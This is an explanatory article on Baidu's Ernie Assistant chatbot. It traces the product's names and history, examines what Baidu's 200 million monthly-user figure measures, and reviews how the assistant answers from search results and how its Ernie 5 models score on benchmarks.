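# Baidu's Ernie Assistant and its 200 million monthly users

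## What is Ernie Assistant, and where did it come from?

Ernie Assistant is an AI chatbot from Baidu, the company that runs China's largest search engine. It is built into the Baidu App, the company's main mobile app, and also works on personal computers. People type or speak a request, and the assistant answers in ordinary language, makes a picture or video, or carries out a small task. In January 2026 Dow Jones Newswires reported that it had passed 200 million monthly active users, and a month later Baidu reported 202 million for December 2025. Its history goes back to Ernie Bot, which Baidu launched in March 2023, and some English reports still use that name for the assistant.

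### Baidu and the Baidu App

Baidu began in 2000 as a search engine, and its founder, Robin Li, still leads it. The company now also sells cloud computing, operates driverless taxis and controls the video-streaming service iQIYI. Baidu's search advertising works much like Google's. The company's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025 filed with the US securities regulator, explains that advertisers bid for the placement of sponsored links and pay each time somebody clicks on one.

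The Baidu App combines a search box with a feed of articles and videos that software selects for each user. Users can also open other companies' pages and services without leaving the app. Baidu counted 679 million monthly active users of the app in December 2025, the same as a year before.

Monthly active users, or MAU, are the people, accounts or devices that use a product at least once in a month. Someone who opens a banking app only on payday counts the same as someone who opens it every morning. Each company decides what to count. Baidu defines MAU in its annual report as the number of mobile devices that launched its apps during the month, so a person with two phones can count twice and a family sharing one tablet counts once.

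Daily active users, or DAU, are the same count for a single day, usually averaged over a period. If 1,000 commuters open a bus-timetable app every day and another 9,000 open it once a month, the app has 10,000 monthly users but only about 1,300 on an average day. A wide gap between the two numbers means most people use the app rarely.

The Baidu App offers AI in two places, both described in Cheng's *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions*. A feature called Baikan puts a picture and a machine-written answer directly into the search results, and a central button at the bottom of the screen opens a chatbot. Only the chatbot is Ernie Assistant. The industry calls the written answers AI search, and by October 2025 roughly 70% of Baidu's mobile result pages contained AI-generated content. A person could therefore read the output of Baidu's models every day without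 opening the assistant.

### Which product has which name

Baidu has had both a standalone AI app and an in-app assistant, and has given them overlapping names. A standalone app is one that people download specifically to use AI, such as ChatGPT. An in-app assistant is an AI function inside an app that people already use for something else, such as the Gemini button in Gmail that drafts a reply. The Chinese research firm QuestMobile calls standalone apps "AI-native apps" and in-app assistants "plug-ins".

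| English name | Chinese name | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie | Wenxin (文心) | Baidu's family of large AI models, the software that produces the answers |
| Ernie Bot | Wenxin Yiyan (文心一言) | The chatbot of 2023, with its own website and standalone app |
| Wenxiaoyan | Wenxiaoyan (文小言) | The same standalone app under its second name |
| Wenxin | Wenxin (文心) | The same standalone app under its third name |
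| Ernie Assistant | Wenxin Zhushou (文心助手) | The in-app assistant in the Baidu App, also on personal computers |

The standalone app reached Apple's App Store by early July 2023 under the name Wenxin Yiyan (Ross, 2023, *"Wen Xin Yi Yan" App is officially on the App Store*). Baidu renamed it Wenxiaoyan on 4 September 2024 (Zhou, *Baidu Wen Xiaoyan enters a new battlefield*). The new version added search to the chatbot, and Analytics India Magazine's *Baidu Brings Search Features to ERNIE Bot, Now Known as Wenxiaoyan* put its audience at more than ten million a month, most of them young. The website kept the old name, and a Baidu press release on 9 September 2025 still directed people to "the ERNIE Bot website" and "the Wenxiaoyan app" (Stockwatch, 2025).

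The app took its third name, Wenxin, within weeks. The exact day is unclear, but *百度文心*, a list of Baidu headlines on the Chinese news site DoNews, includes an item from 20 November 2025 about a change of manager at the "Wenxin app". In March 2026 Baidu shut down a separate AI search app, Tizi AI, after half a year and moved its functions into Wenxin. Wenxin was still in the App Store in June 2026, where Baidu's listing, *文心*, describes it as an all-round AI assistant for phones, computers and the web.

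The name Ernie Assistant (Wenxin Zhushou in Chinese) was in use by 15 October 2025, when *百度搜索宣布文心助手AIGC创作能力升级* (2025), a report on the Chinese news site 环球网, covered an upgrade to the product. Since this was an upgrade, the Chinese name must be somewhat older.

English-language sources have never used the Ernie names consistently. Cheng writes "Ernie Bot" for the chatbot behind the central button, but when Baidu released its Ernie 5.0 model in January 2026, China Daily (2026) called the model "Ernie Bot (Wenxin Yiyan) 5.0". Baidu's own usage also varies. Its results for the last quarter of 2025 give a user figure for "ERNIE Assistant", but the list of consumer products in its annual report for that year includes Ernie Bot and not Ernie Assistant. "Ernie Bot" means the original chatbot in reports from 2023 and 2024, but in reports from 2026 it may mean the assistant, the standalone app or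 the model, and readers have to work out which from the context.

On 25 June 2026, Baidu reduced the confusion by merging the separate websites for Ernie Bot, Wenxin and Ernie Assistant into one. The technology columnist 懂懂 (2026), in *百度文心多站合一，AI进入"统一入口"时代*, gave practical reasons for such mergers across the industry. When an assistant has several entry points, the information a user enters at one isn't available at the others, and the company has to pay for safety work, compliance audits and billing several times over.

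### From Ernie Bot to the Baidu App, 2023 to 2025

Li unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023, about four months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ernie Bot was the first product of its kind from a large Chinese company, but the launch went badly. *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023), a Bloomberg report published in Fortune that October, describes a scripted video in place of a live demonstration and a rollout that alarmed investors.

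Ernie Bot opened to the public in August, when the Chinese government approved a first batch of generative AI services for release, including products from Baidu and from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It drew more than a million users on its first day and for a while topped the download chart of China's iPhone app store. In October Li presented a new model, Ernie 4.0, with live questions this time, and said it matched OpenAI's GPT-4. On 1 November Baidu began charging a subscription to use that model through Ernie Bot. Baidu said it was the first company in China to charge users for such a service.

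Baidu soon lost its lead. ByteDance released its own chatbot, Doubao, in August 2023, and by May 2024 Zhang (2024) reported in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* that it had overtaken Ernie Bot in both downloads and monthly users on iPhones. The figures, from the market-research firm Sensor Tower, left out Android phones, and the gap in downloads was narrow, with almost 9 million for Doubao against 8 million for Ernie in the year to April. They are still good enough evidence that Doubao was gaining, since it had started five months later. Ernie Bot was the only one of China's five leading chatbots with a paid tier, and it had earned less than $500,000 from subscriptions and in-app purchases since launch.

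In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek startled the industry with its cheap and capable models. Lim (2025), in *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*, described threats to Baidu's early lead from several sides. Apple had considered Baidu as its partner for bringing AI functions to iPhones in China, but reportedly struggled to make Baidu's model work on them. In the same week, Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple was working with Alibaba.

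On 13 February 2025 Baidu announced that Ernie Bot would be free for everyone from 1 April. The company cited the falling cost of inference, the computing work a trained model does each time it answers. Lim (2025), in *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product*, put more weight on the price war, which new low-cost releases from DeepSeek and ByteDance had just intensified. The two explanations are compatible, since cheaper inference meant Baidu could afford to stop charging just as free or nearly free rivals made it hard to keep charging. If subscriptions had continued at anything like the rate Sensor Tower had found, Baidu was giving up little revenue. Investors liked the decision, and the shares closed about 5.5% higher in Hong Kong.

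In July 2025 Baidu overhauled its search service, changing the search box, the results page and the services behind them. 环球网 called it the biggest overhaul of Baidu's search in ten years. MediaPost's *Baidu Retools AI Search, Launches Video Generation Model* described the purpose as making the mobile app behave more like a chatbot, so that people could make requests in everyday language, by text, voice or image, instead of typing keywords, and could ask the app to create things as well as find them. By October Baidu was promoting Ernie Assistant as part of Baidu Search. The company's main mass-market chatbot was now in an app that hundreds of millions of people already had, and the standalone app was still available.

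### Why Baidu used an app that people already had

Baidu built its chatbot into its existing service, while its large rivals were investing in separate apps. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, relaunched its Tongyi app as Qwen (Qianwen in Chinese) in November 2025. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Preps Big Revamp of Flagship AI App to Rival ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Alibaba wanted the app to resemble ChatGPT more closely and eventually to earn money from individual users. According to Caixin's *Alibaba Renames AI App to Stand Out in China’s Crowded Chatbot Market* (2025), the new version opened to little more than a dialogue box and was meant to lead users to Alibaba's mapping, shopping and health care services.

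People have to hear of a standalone app, download it, usually register, and then remember to open it again, whereas someone already searching in the Baidu App can reach the assistant with one tap. Cheng describes the aim of Baidu's 2026 branding as sparing users the need to seek out AI, and notes that traffic from inside the app costs the company very little. Newcomers without such an app have to pay to attract users. Cheng puts the industry's planned spending on this competition in 2026 at 6 billion yuan, about $840 million. That includes 1 billion yuan that the internet company Tencent was offering through its chatbot Yuanbao as digital "red envelopes", small cash gifts for the Lunar New Year.

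Cheng compares Baidu with Google, which built its Gemini assistant into Gmail and the Android phone system and says it reached many more Android users that way than through the separate Gemini app. The comparison supports the claim about reach. It is less useful for judging whether people who find an assistant this way come to prefer it, because a tap that takes no effort is weak evidence of interest. People who install Doubao or Qwen have at least decided that they want a chatbot.

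Building the assistant into the Baidu App has other drawbacks. The assistant's mobile audience can hardly outgrow the app's, which had stopped growing by the end of 2025, and the assistant would suffer if people stopped using the app. Some in the industry expect them to. Peter Steinberger, the founder of the AI agent OpenClaw, has said that 80% of the apps on people's phones are already "dead". The assistant could also reduce Baidu's search advertising revenue. Baidu earns money when people click on sponsored links, and a person who gets a full answer from the assistant has less reason to click on anything. A successful standalone chatbot would also draw people away from those links, but Baidu has put the assistant and the links on the same screen.

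Baidu apparently still had to pay people to try Ernie Assistant, even though it was a button in an app they already used. It ran its own red-envelope campaign for the assistant in early 2026, and DoNews reported on 4 February that Tencent's messaging app WeChat had blocked the links.

Baidu and its rivals differ in emphasis. 懂懂, whose column is friendly to Baidu, observes that Doubao, Tongyi and Yuanbao were also moving towards a single main brand that appears in many other products. Baidu has continued to release separate apps. In August 2026 it launched a standalone version of GenFlow, an AI agent for office work that grew out of its document and cloud-storage services (China Daily, 2026). Within days it also released a new version of the office agent inside Baidu Search, the Ernie Assistant "task engine", which 凤凰网's *百度APP升级，办公Agent免费用* (2026) described as free from start to finish.

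## Who counted 200 million users, and what does the figure measure?

Baidu counted the 200 million users, so what the figure measures depends on what Baidu chose to count. A news agency first reported the number on 20 January 2026, citing unnamed people, and Baidu published its own version five weeks later. Both almost certainly come from the company's internal records. Research firms such as QuestMobile make their own estimates by other methods.

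### The report of 20 January 2026

Jiahui Huang wrote the story for Dow Jones Newswires, a news agency whose parent company also publishes the Wall Street Journal. Some outlets therefore credit the Journal, including the South Korean site DigitalToday. In a brief summary there, Hwang wrote that Ernie Assistant had more than 200 million monthly active users, worked in Baidu's search app and on personal computers, and could be used for errands such as booking flights and ordering food.

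Huang attributed the number to people familiar with the matter, a phrase journalists use for sources who have inside knowledge and don't want to be named. Such people may be employees, advisers or business partners, and they may have their own reasons for wanting a number published. This one made Baidu look good, and it appeared four weeks before the Lunar New Year, as China's internet companies were preparing to spend heavily on winning chatbot users. That is a reason for some caution about the source, but Baidu's results later supported the number.

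Other outlets reported the figure without saying which month it covered or what someone had to do to count as a user. They also gave no daily count or earlier figure for comparison, so a reader in January could tell that the audience was large, but not whether it was growing or how often people came back.

Some websites then got the origin of the number wrong. Rallies' *Baidu’s Ernie Assistant Tops 200M MAUs*, a summary for stock investors, said that Baidu had announced the milestone that day, which it had not. It also put the assistant's average growth at 15% a month since late 2023, a rate that does not appear in the results Baidu published in February. ChoZan's *Baidu AI*, a marketing firm's guide to the company, said that "multiple independent reports" had confirmed the figure, but the example it gave was coverage that repeated the Journal's story and added no evidence. ChoZan also gave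 January, the month the news came out, as the date of the milestone.

### Baidu's own figure

In its results for the last quarter of 2025, published on 26 February 2026, Baidu reported 202 million monthly active users for Ernie Assistant in December and 679 million for the Baidu App. Robin Li told investors on a conference call that day that the assistant had passed 200 million in December, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q4 2025 Baidu Inc Earnings Call*. Huang's sources had probably seen the December count, which would have been new in the third week of January.

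Baidu gives the same numbers in its *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), which it filed in Hong Kong because its shares trade there as well as in New York. This filing does not independently confirm the numbers, since the Hong Kong stock exchange says in an opening notice that it takes no responsibility for the contents and makes no statement about their accuracy.

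According to a footnote in both documents, the user figures come from Baidu's internal records and have not been audited. The lack of an audit is not a major concern, because auditors mainly check a company's accounts, and user numbers usually fall outside that work. The quarterly revenue figures in the same release were also unaudited. Baidu had good reason not to invent a number, since securities law penalises companies that mislead their investors. The larger risk is a generous definition, because a company can pick the rule that gives the highest count, report the result accurately, and still leave readers with an inflated idea of how many people use the product.

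Baidu compared the app's figure with the previous year's but not the assistant's, so the release gives the size of the assistant's audience at one moment but not its growth. Li attributed the rise above 200 million to new features for handling images and other media besides text, which he said users had received well. He may be right, but the search overhaul of July 2025 could also have sent people to the assistant, whatever they thought of the new features. The release doesn't include monthly figures for the second half of 2025, which would help to separate the two explanations.

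### Is that 30% of the Baidu App's users?

The assistant's 202 million users are equal to 29.7% of the Baidu App's 679 million. KrASIA's *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth* also described the assistant's audience as roughly 30% of the app's user base. This means that most people who opened the Baidu App in December did not use the assistant, but the percentage is only a rough guide because the two numbers may not cover the same people.

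The main problem with the comparison is that Baidu's figure for the app covers only mobile devices, while Ernie Assistant also runs on PCs. If, for illustration, 40 million of the 202 million used the assistant only on a computer, the other 162 million would have used it in the app, and the share of app users would drop to 24%. Li described the product on the call as "the AI chatbot integrated across our platform", which leaves open whether the count also includes people who reached the assistant through other Baidu products.

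The share could instead be higher, because the app's figure counts devices while the assistant's may count accounts. In that case, a person with two phones would add two to the 679 million but only one to the 202 million. If the 679 million devices belonged to, say, 600 million people, 34% of them would be using the assistant. Baidu has not released the numbers needed to determine the actual share.

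### What makes a user "active"?

The device rule in Baidu's annual report works well for a whole app but not for Ernie Assistant, which is a function inside the Baidu App. Taken literally, the rule would count every device that opened the app, giving the assistant 679 million users, and would leave out everyone on a computer.

Baidu must therefore use some other rule for the assistant, and it does not appear to have published one. The results release gives the figure without a definition, and Li did not define it when he announced it on the call. At least three rules are plausible. Baidu could count everyone who saw an answer written by its AI, everyone who opened the assistant, or everyone who sent it a message.

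The choice of what counts as use can change the result several times over. In an invented example, a small search app has 1,000 users in a month, each with one phone. Of these, 600 run a search and see an AI-written answer at the top of the results. Some 250 tap the assistant's button at least once, including people who hit it by accident or look around and leave. Only 100 type or speak a message to it.

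| Rule for an "active" user of the assistant | Monthly active users (invented) |
|---|---|
| Saw an AI-written answer | 600 |
| Opened the assistant | 250 |
| Sent the assistant a message | 100 |

All three counts accurately describe the same people's activity in the same month. A company trying to impress investors could report 600, while a sceptical rival could point out that only 100 people had chatted with the chatbot.

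Baidu's other figures make it unlikely that the 202 million includes everyone who merely saw an AI answer, which would be the loosest rule for counting users. About 70% of Baidu's mobile result pages contained AI-generated content. If that content was spread evenly across searches, a person who ran three searches in a month would have had a 97% chance of seeing some (the chance of missing it three times is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%). A count of everyone who saw an AI answer would then be close to a count of everyone who searched. For that count to be only 202 million, more than two-thirds of the devices that opened the Baidu App in December would have had to go the whole month with hardly any searches. Many people do open the app just to read its feed of articles and videos, and AI content is surely more common for some kinds of question than for others, but so little searching still seems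 unlikely on a search company's main app.

Baidu may count everyone who opens the assistant or only those who send it a message, and nothing it has published shows which. The difference could be large. The assistant's central button is easy to tap by accident, so a count of openings would include an unknown number of people who never meant to use a chatbot.

### Devices, people and frequency

Even with a strict rule, 202 million active users may be fewer than 202 million people. Someone who uses the assistant on both a phone and a computer may be counted twice, and Baidu could detect the overlap through an account only if the person had logged in on both. In the invented example, if 30 of the 100 people who sent a message also sent one from a computer, a count of devices would give 130 and a count of people would give 100. Because Ernie Assistant runs on phones and computers, it is more prone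 to double counting than a phone-only product.

Li also treated devices as people on the February call. Baidu had just added the AI agent OpenClaw to its app, and Li said that the app's around 700 million monthly users meant "almost half of the Chinese population" had easy access to it. China has about 1.4 billion people, so this is right if every device belongs to a different person, but under Baidu's own definition some devices share an owner.

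The monthly count also doesn't show how often people used the assistant. Baidu gave no daily figure for December in its results. The assistant's daily active users rose 83% in the year to June 2026, according to *百度文心助手推出任务引擎2.0，日活用户同比增长 83%，日均对话轮次增长超 2 倍* (2026), a company announcement that Caijing's site carried that August with a warning to readers to check the contents for themselves. The announcement did not give the number of daily users at the start or end of that year. An 83% rise could take an audience from 10 million to 18 million, or from 60 million to 110 million. Compared with December's 202 million monthly users, 18 million would be about one user in eleven on a given day, and 110 million would be more than half.

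### Baidu's earlier totals for Ernie Bot

Baidu had announced 200 million users once before. In April 2024, Li told a developer conference in Shenzhen that Ernie Bot had attracted more than 200 million, a claim covered in the South China Morning Post's *Baidu claims 200 million users for Ernie chatbot*. The figure was one of several totals Baidu gave for Ernie Bot between 2023 and 2024.

| Date | Users of Ernie Bot, according to Baidu |
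|---|---|
| October 2023 | 45 million |
| December 2023 | More than 100 million |
| April 2024 | More than 200 million |
| Mid-2024 | 300 million |
| November 2024 | 430 million |

Fortune (2023) reported the first of these figures. The Standard's *Baidu says AI chatbot Ernie Bot has amassed 200 million users* gives the December and April figures, and TechNode (2024) gives the 300 million figure. The last figure comes from a Baidu press release (2024).

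These figures were almost certainly running totals of everyone who had ever used the chatbot or signed up for it. Fan and Wang (2024), in *Ernie Bot helps Baidu double down on AI push*, described the April figure as users gained since the chatbot's debut in March 2023, and Baidu wrote in its November release that Ernie Bot "has amassed 430 million users". A report by 环球网 on the November announcement used the term 用户规模 ("user scale") and gave no time period. DIGITIMES (2025) called the 430 million a registered user base, which would mean people who had created an account, but Baidu's release doesn't use the word "registered".

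Outside estimates of monthly use were far lower. Yicai Global's *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November* cites QuestMobile's estimate that Ernie Bot had about 10 million monthly active users in November 2024, the month Baidu announced 430 million. Jiang's *China's hottest AI bot?* cites an estimate of 12.5 million for late 2024 from the tracking site Aicpb.com, by which time the app was called Wenxiaoyan. Both estimates cover only the standalone app, while Baidu's total probably includes website users, so the real gap was smaller than it looks, but closing it would have required hundreds of millions of monthly website visitors.

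A national survey supports the same conclusion. The China Internet Network Information Center found that 16.4% of the population, or about 230 million people, used generative AI products of any kind by June 2024. Baidu Tech Salon's *China’s Generative AI Landscape 2024*, an English summary of the survey, gives the number as 2.3 billion, which is more than China's whole population. The mistake probably comes from converting the Chinese unit 亿 (a hundred million). Around the same time, Baidu claimed 300 million users for Ernie Bot alone. One chatbot cannot have had more users than all generative AI products combined, so Baidu's total must have included many people who had stopped using it or many who were counted more than once.

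The summary also ranks Ernie Bot first among Chinese AI products, with 11.5%. If that is a share of the 230 million, it is about 26 million people, less than a tenth of Baidu's total. Ernie Bot could have been the most widely used chatbot in China at that point and still have had far fewer regular users than the headline number suggests.

Some reporters confused a running total of users with a count of active users. ZDNET's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie Bot passes 200 million users, in just eight months* wrote in April 2024 that the chatbot had more than 200 million "active users", although Li had said only that it had attracted 200 million users in total. Anyone who reads that article today could easily conclude that Baidu reached its January 2026 milestone almost two years earlier than it did.

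Baidu's figures for daily requests don't show how many people were active either. TechNode reported that the chatbot was handling 500 million queries a day in mid-2024. Divided among 300 million users, that is 1.7 queries each, which would mean that practically everyone who had ever tried Ernie Bot was still using it daily. If QuestMobile's count of 10 million monthly users is used instead, it is 50 queries per person every day. Neither is believable. The number makes more sense as a count of requests to the Ernie model from all sources, including other companies' software connected through an API. The Standard reported 200 million such requests a day in April 2024, and Baidu's press release that November reported 1.5 billion, up from 50 million a year earlier. The mid-2024 figure of 500 million fits between the April and November figures.

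### Did Baidu lose more than half its users?

The figures of 430 million users in November 2024 and 202 million in December 2025 measure different things. The first is a running total for Ernie Bot, a chatbot with its own website and app. The second counts one month's users of Ernie Assistant, which is available inside the Baidu App and on computers. Some reports, including ChoZan's, call both products "Ernie Bot", which makes the lower figure look even more like a collapse in use.

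Baidu's figure of 430 million users is a running total, so it could not have fallen even if everyone had stopped using Ernie Bot in December 2024. Comparing it with the 200 million monthly users therefore does not show that Baidu lost 230 million users.

DIGITIMES took the wide gap between Ernie Bot's registered and active users as a sign of a troubling decline in engagement. The gap alone is weak evidence, because it tends to widen as any product ages and people who tried it once stay in the registered total. The same article has better evidence in its download figures, which fell from a peak of 1.5 million in September 2023 to about 612,000 in December 2024. The standalone app was therefore attracting far fewer new people than it had at the start.

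Comparing QuestMobile's estimate of 10 million monthly users in November 2024 with Baidu's 202 million in December 2025 is just as misleading, though both are monthly counts and would imply that Baidu's chatbot audience grew twentyfold in thirteen months. The lower number is an outside estimate for an app that people had to download, while the higher one is Baidu's own count, by an unpublished rule, for a button in an app already on hundreds of millions of phones. Baidu clearly put a chatbot within reach of many more people in that time, but measuring how much its audience grew would require monthly figures for the in-app assistant from 2024, counted by the same rule, and Baidu's results for 2025 contain none.

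## How does the assistant work, and how good are its answers?

Ernie Assistant combines a language model with Baidu's search engine and other online services, so a bad answer can come from the model or from the material it used. In Baidu's own tests, its 2026 models were strong at recalling facts and weaker at hard mathematics and programming. Members of the public who compared unlabelled answers also ranked Ernie well. There is much less evidence from outside the company on whether the app's answers are true.

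### One question, two routes

If someone with a sore back asks in the Baidu App's search box whether acupuncture would help, Baikan's AI answer appears at the top of the results page, above the ordinary links. Many people will read only that answer before closing the app.

The same person could tap the central button and ask Ernie Assistant the question. The assistant replies in a message, and the person can write back that they take blood-thinning drugs, or ask what to discuss with a doctor. The chat mainly adds follow-up questions, since each message can build on the ones before it.

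Baidu quickly added AI-generated text to its search results. The first three figures below come from Baidu's results for the second quarter of 2025 (Baidu, 2025).

| Date | Mobile result pages containing AI-generated content |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 35% |
| End of June 2025 | More than 50% |
| July 2025 | 64% |
| October 2025 | About 70% |

The share of search result pages with AI-generated content rose by 29 percentage points between April and July, but by only about six in the next three months. Some searches probably don't need a written answer. Somebody who types the name of a bank, for example, usually wants the bank's website. The figures count any AI-generated content on a page, so they don't show how often a full answer appeared at the top.

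In August 2026 Baidu added interactive results. In an example from the company's announcement on Caijing's site, a user who searches for how a concave lens forms images can move an object on the screen and watch the image change position and size. The feature covers the most common school exam topics in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and some history and geography. 凤凰网 reported that a child at the launch who was about to start fourth grade needed two minutes with the feature to understand a standard arithmetic problem about planting trees at intervals.

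Baidu said these interactive results had an audience of more than 400 million, about twice its December figure for Ernie Assistant. The two counts may cover different lengths of time, but the gap is another sign that the assistant's figure leaves out people who only saw AI content in their search results.

### How a model answers from web pages

A language model working alone writes from patterns it learned in training. It has no information about later events, and when it lacks a fact it may make up a plausible one, which engineers call a hallucination. Search companies reduce both problems with retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches for relevant pages and gives the model the question and the most relevant passages, and the model writes its answer from those passages.

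In June 2025, members of Baidu's search team published a design for such a system in *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The design divides the work among four programs built on language models. The Master estimates how hard the question is. An easy question, such as the personal name of Emperor Wu of Han, goes straight to the Writer, which answers from the model's own knowledge. If the question needs information from the web, the Executor searches before the Writer answers. If the pages don't contain enough information, it rewords the query and searches again. The Planner runs only when a question takes several steps.

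Their example of a harder question is whether Emperor Wu or Julius Caesar was older, and by how many years. No single page is likely to compare the two men's ages, so the Planner splits the question into smaller ones. The Executor looks up the birth years, usually given as 156 BC for the emperor and 100 BC for Caesar, settles any disagreement between sources, and subtracts to get 56 years. The Writer then turns the result into a readable answer.

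Li and colleagues present this as a blueprint, not a description of one product, so the live service may differ. It still helps explain how answers go wrong. The search can turn up a poor page, or the model can misread a good one. In a question with several steps, an early mistake carries through to the end. For example, a wrong birth year gives a wrong difference even if the subtraction is correct.

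Speed is another difficulty, since people expect search results almost at once. Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1 model took 2.91 seconds to produce its first token (a word or part of a word) and then wrote about 30 tokens a second. One remedy they discuss is semantic caching, or storing an answer and reusing it when somebody asks nearly the same thing. They cite research in which about 31% of queries resembled an earlier one.

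Reusing an answer is harmless when two people ask about the history of Hawaii in different words, but it is riskier for health questions. "Is acupuncture safe?" and "Is acupuncture safe on blood thinners?" are worded similarly but need different answers.

### Booking flights, ordering food and office work

To run errands, the assistant connects to partners including the travel agency Trip.com, the food-delivery company Meituan and the online retailer JD.com, as well as to Baidu's own map and health services. Language models generally handle such jobs by turning an everyday request into a form that another company's software can process. For example, the model has to turn "Get me to Chengdu on Friday morning" into a departure city, a destination, a date, a range of times and a number of passengers. If the user left one of these out, the model has to ask or guess.

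In the design by Li and colleagues, the Planner picks a suitable tool from a catalogue, and if that tool fails, the system switches to another that does the same job. This works well for a weather forecast, but retrying a purchase could buy a second ticket if the first attempt went through without a confirmation. Booking therefore needs safeguards that lookups don't, most importantly a pause for the traveller to check the name, date and price before paying.

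Office work carries less of this risk, because the user can read a document before doing anything with it. On 20 August 2026 Baidu released version 2.0 of the assistant's task engine, the part that carries out longer jobs. The user sets a goal, and the engine plans the steps, collects information and delivers a finished file. Baidu promises that no human has to intervene along the way. The engine can also start work at a set time or after a chosen event, so a user who wants to lose weight can ask for a plan and have the assistant keep following up on it.

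At the launch, presenters used the engine to write an investment analysis and make slides from a one-sentence request. Somalia's ambassador to China showed a presentation on cooperation between Somali and Chinese companies, for which the engine had gathered data on both countries' seafood. 凤凰网 also reported Baidu's claims that the engine covers more than 400 professional skills and has made the whole process three times as efficient. The efficiency claim is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks Baidu timed and what it compared them with.

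Standard tests are better evidence than demonstrations, which companies choose themselves. According to Baidu's announcement, the task engine came first in July on PinchBench v2, a test of AI agents, with a success rate of 94.6%. In August it also came first in a comparison by SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that tests AI models, ahead of agents from Xiaomi, Tencent and Moonshot AI.

These are good results, though a 94.6% success rate still means that about one task in every 18 or 19 fails. When the engine works without supervision, the user may have to check the finished report to find the failure. Both tests measured how well agents complete set jobs, not whether the assistant's everyday answers are true.

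### The Ernie 5 models

Baidu released several versions of Ernie 5 in 2026. The table gives sizes in parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 5.0 | 22 January | 2.4 trillion parameters; works with text, images, audio and video |
| Ernie 5.1 | May | More compact, with stronger text and reasoning, according to Baidu |
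| Ernie 5.5 Flash Base | Early November | 280 billion parameters; a raw model for developers to train further |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview | Mid-November | The same size, with the further training that makes a model useful for tasks |

Ernie 5.0 came out two days after the Dow Jones story, so its formal release cannot explain the assistant's audience in December.

Ernie 5.0 and the 5.5 Flash models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each model contains many small networks, called experts, and a routing program sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore hold a great deal of information while doing relatively little calculation for each token.

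Baidu's ERNIE Team (2026) reports in *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* that the model uses less than 3% of its parameters at a time. It has 2.4 trillion parameters in total, so fewer than 72 billion are active at once. Ernie 5.5 Flash activates 14 billion of its 280 billion parameters, or 5%.

The engineers also trained Ernie 5.0 so that the same training run could produce smaller models. A version with about 36% of the total parameters and 54% of the active ones performed nearly as well as the full model. Smaller models help a search company answer huge numbers of questions quickly and cheaply. Cheng reports that Baidu has split its model work between a unit that pursues top benchmark scores and another that makes smaller, faster models.

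The model that answers in the Baidu App may therefore be smaller than the one in Baidu's benchmark tables. It may also not be an Ernie model, because users can choose a DeepSeek model instead.

### Do the benchmarks support Baidu's claims?

When Ernie 5.0 came out, Baidu said that its language and multimedia abilities surpassed those of OpenAI's GPT-5 High and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro across more than 40 benchmarks. The technical report supports a weaker claim. Ernie 5.0 scored higher than GPT-5 High on 12 of the 21 language tests in the report's main table and lower on the other nine. It scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model that Baidu left out of its claim, on nine of the tests and lower on 12.

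| Test | What it measures | Ernie 5.0 | GPT-5 High | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 74.0 | 51.3 | 69.3 |
| ChineseSimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 86.0 | 75.1 | 84.1 |
| BrowseComp-zh | Finding obscure facts on the Chinese web | 64.7 | 61.9 | 63.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 83.8 | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 79.6 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
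| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 76.2 | 81.7 | 86.3 |

Ernie 5.0's results suit a search company, since it led on factual questions, which are much of what people type into a search box. It was furthest behind in competition mathematics. Its SimpleQA score of 74 still means that it did not correctly answer about a quarter of the questions. Retrieved pages should help with many of those, so the assistant could do better than the model alone if the search finds good pages.

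Baidu ran these tests itself, with its own evaluation software. It doesn't seem to have reported only favorable results, since the ERNIE Team included the losses and acknowledged a "moderate gap" on the hardest reasoning tests. The larger problem is that OpenAI published the SimpleQA questions in 2024. Any model trained since then may have had them in its training data, which would make its factual recall look better than it is.

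Robin Li had attributed the assistant's growth to new features for images and other media, and Ernie 5.0's results in this area were mixed. It scored 90.1 on GenEval, a test of whether generated pictures match their descriptions, close behind Alibaba's specialised Qwen-Image at 91.0. It came second to Google's Veo 3 among the four video generators in the comparison. However, it scored below GPT-5 High and both Gemini models on all three tests of video understanding.

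The next version, Ernie 5.1, did better in an outside ranking. On LMArena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Baidu (2026) reported in May that Ernie 5.1 ranked first among Chinese models on both the site's text leaderboard and its leaderboard for models that search the web, where it was fourth in the world.

The search ranking is closer to what Ernie Assistant does than most of the tests in Baidu's table are, and the company didn't control the votes. But voters pick the answer they prefer, so a clear, confident answer can win even if it contains an error they have no reason to suspect.

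In August, Baidu's managers told investors that Ernie would return to the industry's top tier (TechNode, *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier*, 2026), which implies that it was no longer there. This is compatible with the LMArena results from three months earlier, because a model can lead its Chinese rivals in popular votes and still be well behind the world's best models at harder tasks.

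Ernie 5.5 was Baidu's next attempt. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) describes the release of Flash Base as a change of course for Li, who had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap". In Baidu's tests, Flash Base beat DeepSeek's comparable base model at programming and came slightly behind it on SimpleQA. The model is more accurately called "open-weight" than "open-source". Anyone can download the parameters, but according to the software directory TrustList, in *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), Baidu uses its own licence, which sets specific terms for commercial use.

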